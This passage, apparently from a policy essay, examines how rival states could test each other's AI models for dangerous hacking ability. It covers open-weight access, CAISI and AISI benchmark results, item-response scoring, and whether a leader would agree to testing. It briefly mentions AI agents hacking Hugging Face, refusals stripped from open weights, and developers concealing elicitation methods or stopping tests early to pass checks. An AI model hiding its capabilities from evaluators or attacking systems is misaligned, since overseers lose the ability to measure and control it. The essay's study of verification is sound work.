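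| Chance of the ability after a pass | 67% | 2.4% |

A can be fairly confident in B's model, with an estimated 2.4% chance that it breaks the agreement, but B should still put the chance that A's model breaks it at 67%. Testers as good as A's would lower B's estimate only to 29%. To lower it to 2.4%, they could miss only one dangerous model in 160. B therefore needs deeper access than A does, but A has more reason than B to protect its model.

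### Published weights

When B's developers publish a model's weights, A can test the model without asking B for access or revealing its own elicitation methods. A's testers can fine-tune it on their own computers, where B can't watch them.

American testers can do this with many of China's best models. Chinese testers can do it with gpt-oss, but not with the leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese models at the price and performance the market wanted.

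Without the weights, a Chinese tester would have to query an American model with its safeguards on, if the company allowed access from China at all. Hugging Face ran into such safeguards when OpenAI's agents hacked it. Clement Delangue, who runs the company, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards had stopped his team from using closed American models in its defence, so it used an open Chinese one (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). No Chinese government institute seems to have published a test of a leading American model with its safeguards off.

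Worst-case testing is expensive even with open weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and training all of them with a common method would take about 560 H100 chips, which a government can afford but most independent testers can't. B could also keep its strongest model secret, and it would have a reason to stop publishing models if publication made them easier for A to disqualify.

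### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The American testing centre CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. In the first, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Later evaluations also found large gaps in hacking:

| Chinese model | Hacking benchmark | Its score | American score |
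|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

DeepSeek V3.1 had also scored 40% on Cybench, and CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on it overall.

For the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the Chinese developers never saw the exercises. It reached the American models through their companies' interfaces. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that this was not worst-case testing. It describes no fine-tuning, and CAISI tested no version with the built-in refusals removed. Anyone with the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound.

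CAISI had the American models' external safety filters switched off for the capability tests, and the Chinese models ran without such filters. Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's hacking scores much, because it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system). The limit on computation may have mattered more. CAISI used a simple agent with a budget of 1 million tokens per hacking challenge, counting input tokens at a discount. AISI found that leading models' hacking ability was still rising at budgets of tens of millions of tokens. Government testers may have gone further in private, but the published results come mostly from methods that need no access to the weights.

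Kimi K3 became available online on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have held the weights back. The findings could have made the most difference at that stage, but the two organizations also had the least access then, because the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). They also ran arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

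On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. If the agreement's test was whether a model could carry out the attack at all, China was about three months behind, but it was further behind if the test was whether a model could do so reliably.

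Testers who have a model's weights can run their own copy of it, as Irregular did for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The company ran Kimi K3 on three sets of hacking tests and found it particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

### From scores to months

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

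1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If A and B's intrusion exercises were all equally hard and DeepSeek's model solved 20% of them, GPT-5.5 would solve about 78%. The Chinese model would pass easily and the American one would fail. These are overall scores, however, and the gap in hacking alone could be different.

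CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, because it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with others only about two months old. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace most of CAISI's gap to three of its nine benchmarks. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest. A second benchmark was private, and CAISI scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. They also argue that simple agents don't bring out the full ability of models trained to work with more elaborate software.

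CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running DeepSeek's model correctly. These steps make deliberate selection or a faulty set-up less likely, but they don't answer the complaint about simple agents. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, because AI benchmark data often differ from the human exam results for which statisticians developed item response theory. CAISI fitted its statistical model to 35 AI systems, far fewer than the students who take a typical national exam.

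Beijing also has a political reason for doubt. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. A low score for a Chinese model suited that message. Under the grid agreement, A's testers would have the opposite incentive, because they would be trying to get the highest score they could from B's model.

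### How long is the American lead?

Other estimates of the lead vary with the tests and with the models compared:

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023, on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
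| Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The other two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long an open model took to match a given score after a closed model first reached it. Using only Chinese open models gives almost the same recent results.

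The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models train, perhaps unintentionally, on material resembling the public ones. If so, a rival relying on public benchmarks would overestimate those models. But some of the difference may come from the private benchmarks. Their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work less well, and OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

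A single release can also change opinions quickly. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Within a week, the British and American testers had found the model far behind in hacking. A and B would therefore need a separate estimate for hacking, because a model can be nearly level in writing or general coding but well behind in the one ability an agreement limits.

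The gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, as export controls limit China's access to chips and Washington tries to stop distillation. Comparing the number of chips in each country is not enough to measure the gap in computing power. An article in Just Security accuses Chinese developers of smuggling in American-designed chips and using data centres abroad, and an official count of chips inside China would miss both.

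All these comparisons use released models. Either country could have a stronger model in reserve, and A and B would need to know about those models too.

### Would the leader agree to be tested?

Some argue that a leading state has no reason to take part, because showing a rival how far ahead it is would weaken the lasting advantage it expects from its lead. Daley agrees, and notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that they were roughly equal and both vulnerable. An AI race that one side could win permanently might offer no such basis for agreement.

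But Daley also describes conditions in which both sides would benefit from warning each other about major advances. Both would have to expect development to continue, neither could expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the downsides of emergency efforts to catch up would have to outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The leader gives up less by agreeing to warn than by agreeing to a limit, because it can keep building.

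The choice depends on how likely the lead is to last. Let q be that probability, D what A loses by warning B if the lead lasts, and W what A gains from B's warnings if it doesn't. A should take part if

(1 − q)W > qD, or q < W / (W + D)

If D is three times W, A should join only if it thinks the chance of a lasting lead is below 25%.

Both camps can find support in the record so far. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. But China has usually matched American models within a year. The camps disagree mainly about whether a lead of a few months could be decisive, for instance if AI began to improve itself quickly, and past gaps don't show whether it could.

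American policy in September 2026 was more consistent with the case for warning than with the case for testing. Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and later that week, just before his summit with Xi, he wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Roytburg reports that Trump's Treasury secretary was proposing the incident channel that same week.

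### Could unequal terms make the bargain fair?

A could offer to use only the methods that B already knows. This would protect A's secrets, but it would help A far more than B. Suppose B's methods elicit a score of 45% from B's model and 50% from A's, while A's private methods elicit 68% from A's own. Both models pass. A has learned roughly what B can do today, but B doesn't know that A's engineers can take A's model over the limit.

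Deeper access for B would help more. B might get 40 days to A's 20, along with a helpful-only model and a record of the model's reasoning. But B's testers still couldn't use methods they hadn't discovered. A could also be required to declare the highest score its own engineers had achieved on the agreed exercises. Declaring the score wouldn't reveal A's methods, and a false declaration would be a clearer violation than A's engineers stopping a test early. B would still need whistleblowers or spies to learn that the score was false.

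A might want something in return for these extra obligations, or B might ask for compensation if A refused them. According to Roytburg, looser controls on American chips were one of Xi's main requests in September. Trading chips for access to China's unpublished models could give Washington more assurance, but it would also shrink the lead that made the terms unequal.

Checks that don't depend on the tester's skill would suit B better. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, proposes that states prove narrow claims without revealing weights or test questions. One such claim is that a group of chips is only running models, not training them. If the equipment is reliable, B can check this as well as A can. This check would stop A from fine-tuning a model on those chips but wouldn't show what A's existing models can do.

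A might also share something without asking for anything in return, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union its designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as a leader sharing technology in its own interest, since both countries wanted to avoid an accidental escalation.

Few AI techniques would clearly serve the leader's interests in this way and be as safe to explain as the early locks were. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing a method that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval, provided that sharing it reveals nothing sensitive. They also warn that safety techniques can improve a model's performance, as training on human feedback does.

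A's findings may be easier to share than its methods. If A discovered that a little fine-tuning would let B's next open model attack a power grid, it could warn B privately before B published the weights. The warning would benefit both states, because criminals anywhere could download the model once it was published. But B couldn't verify the warning unless A revealed how it had trained the model, and B might suspect that A mainly wanted to keep a cheap competitor off the market.
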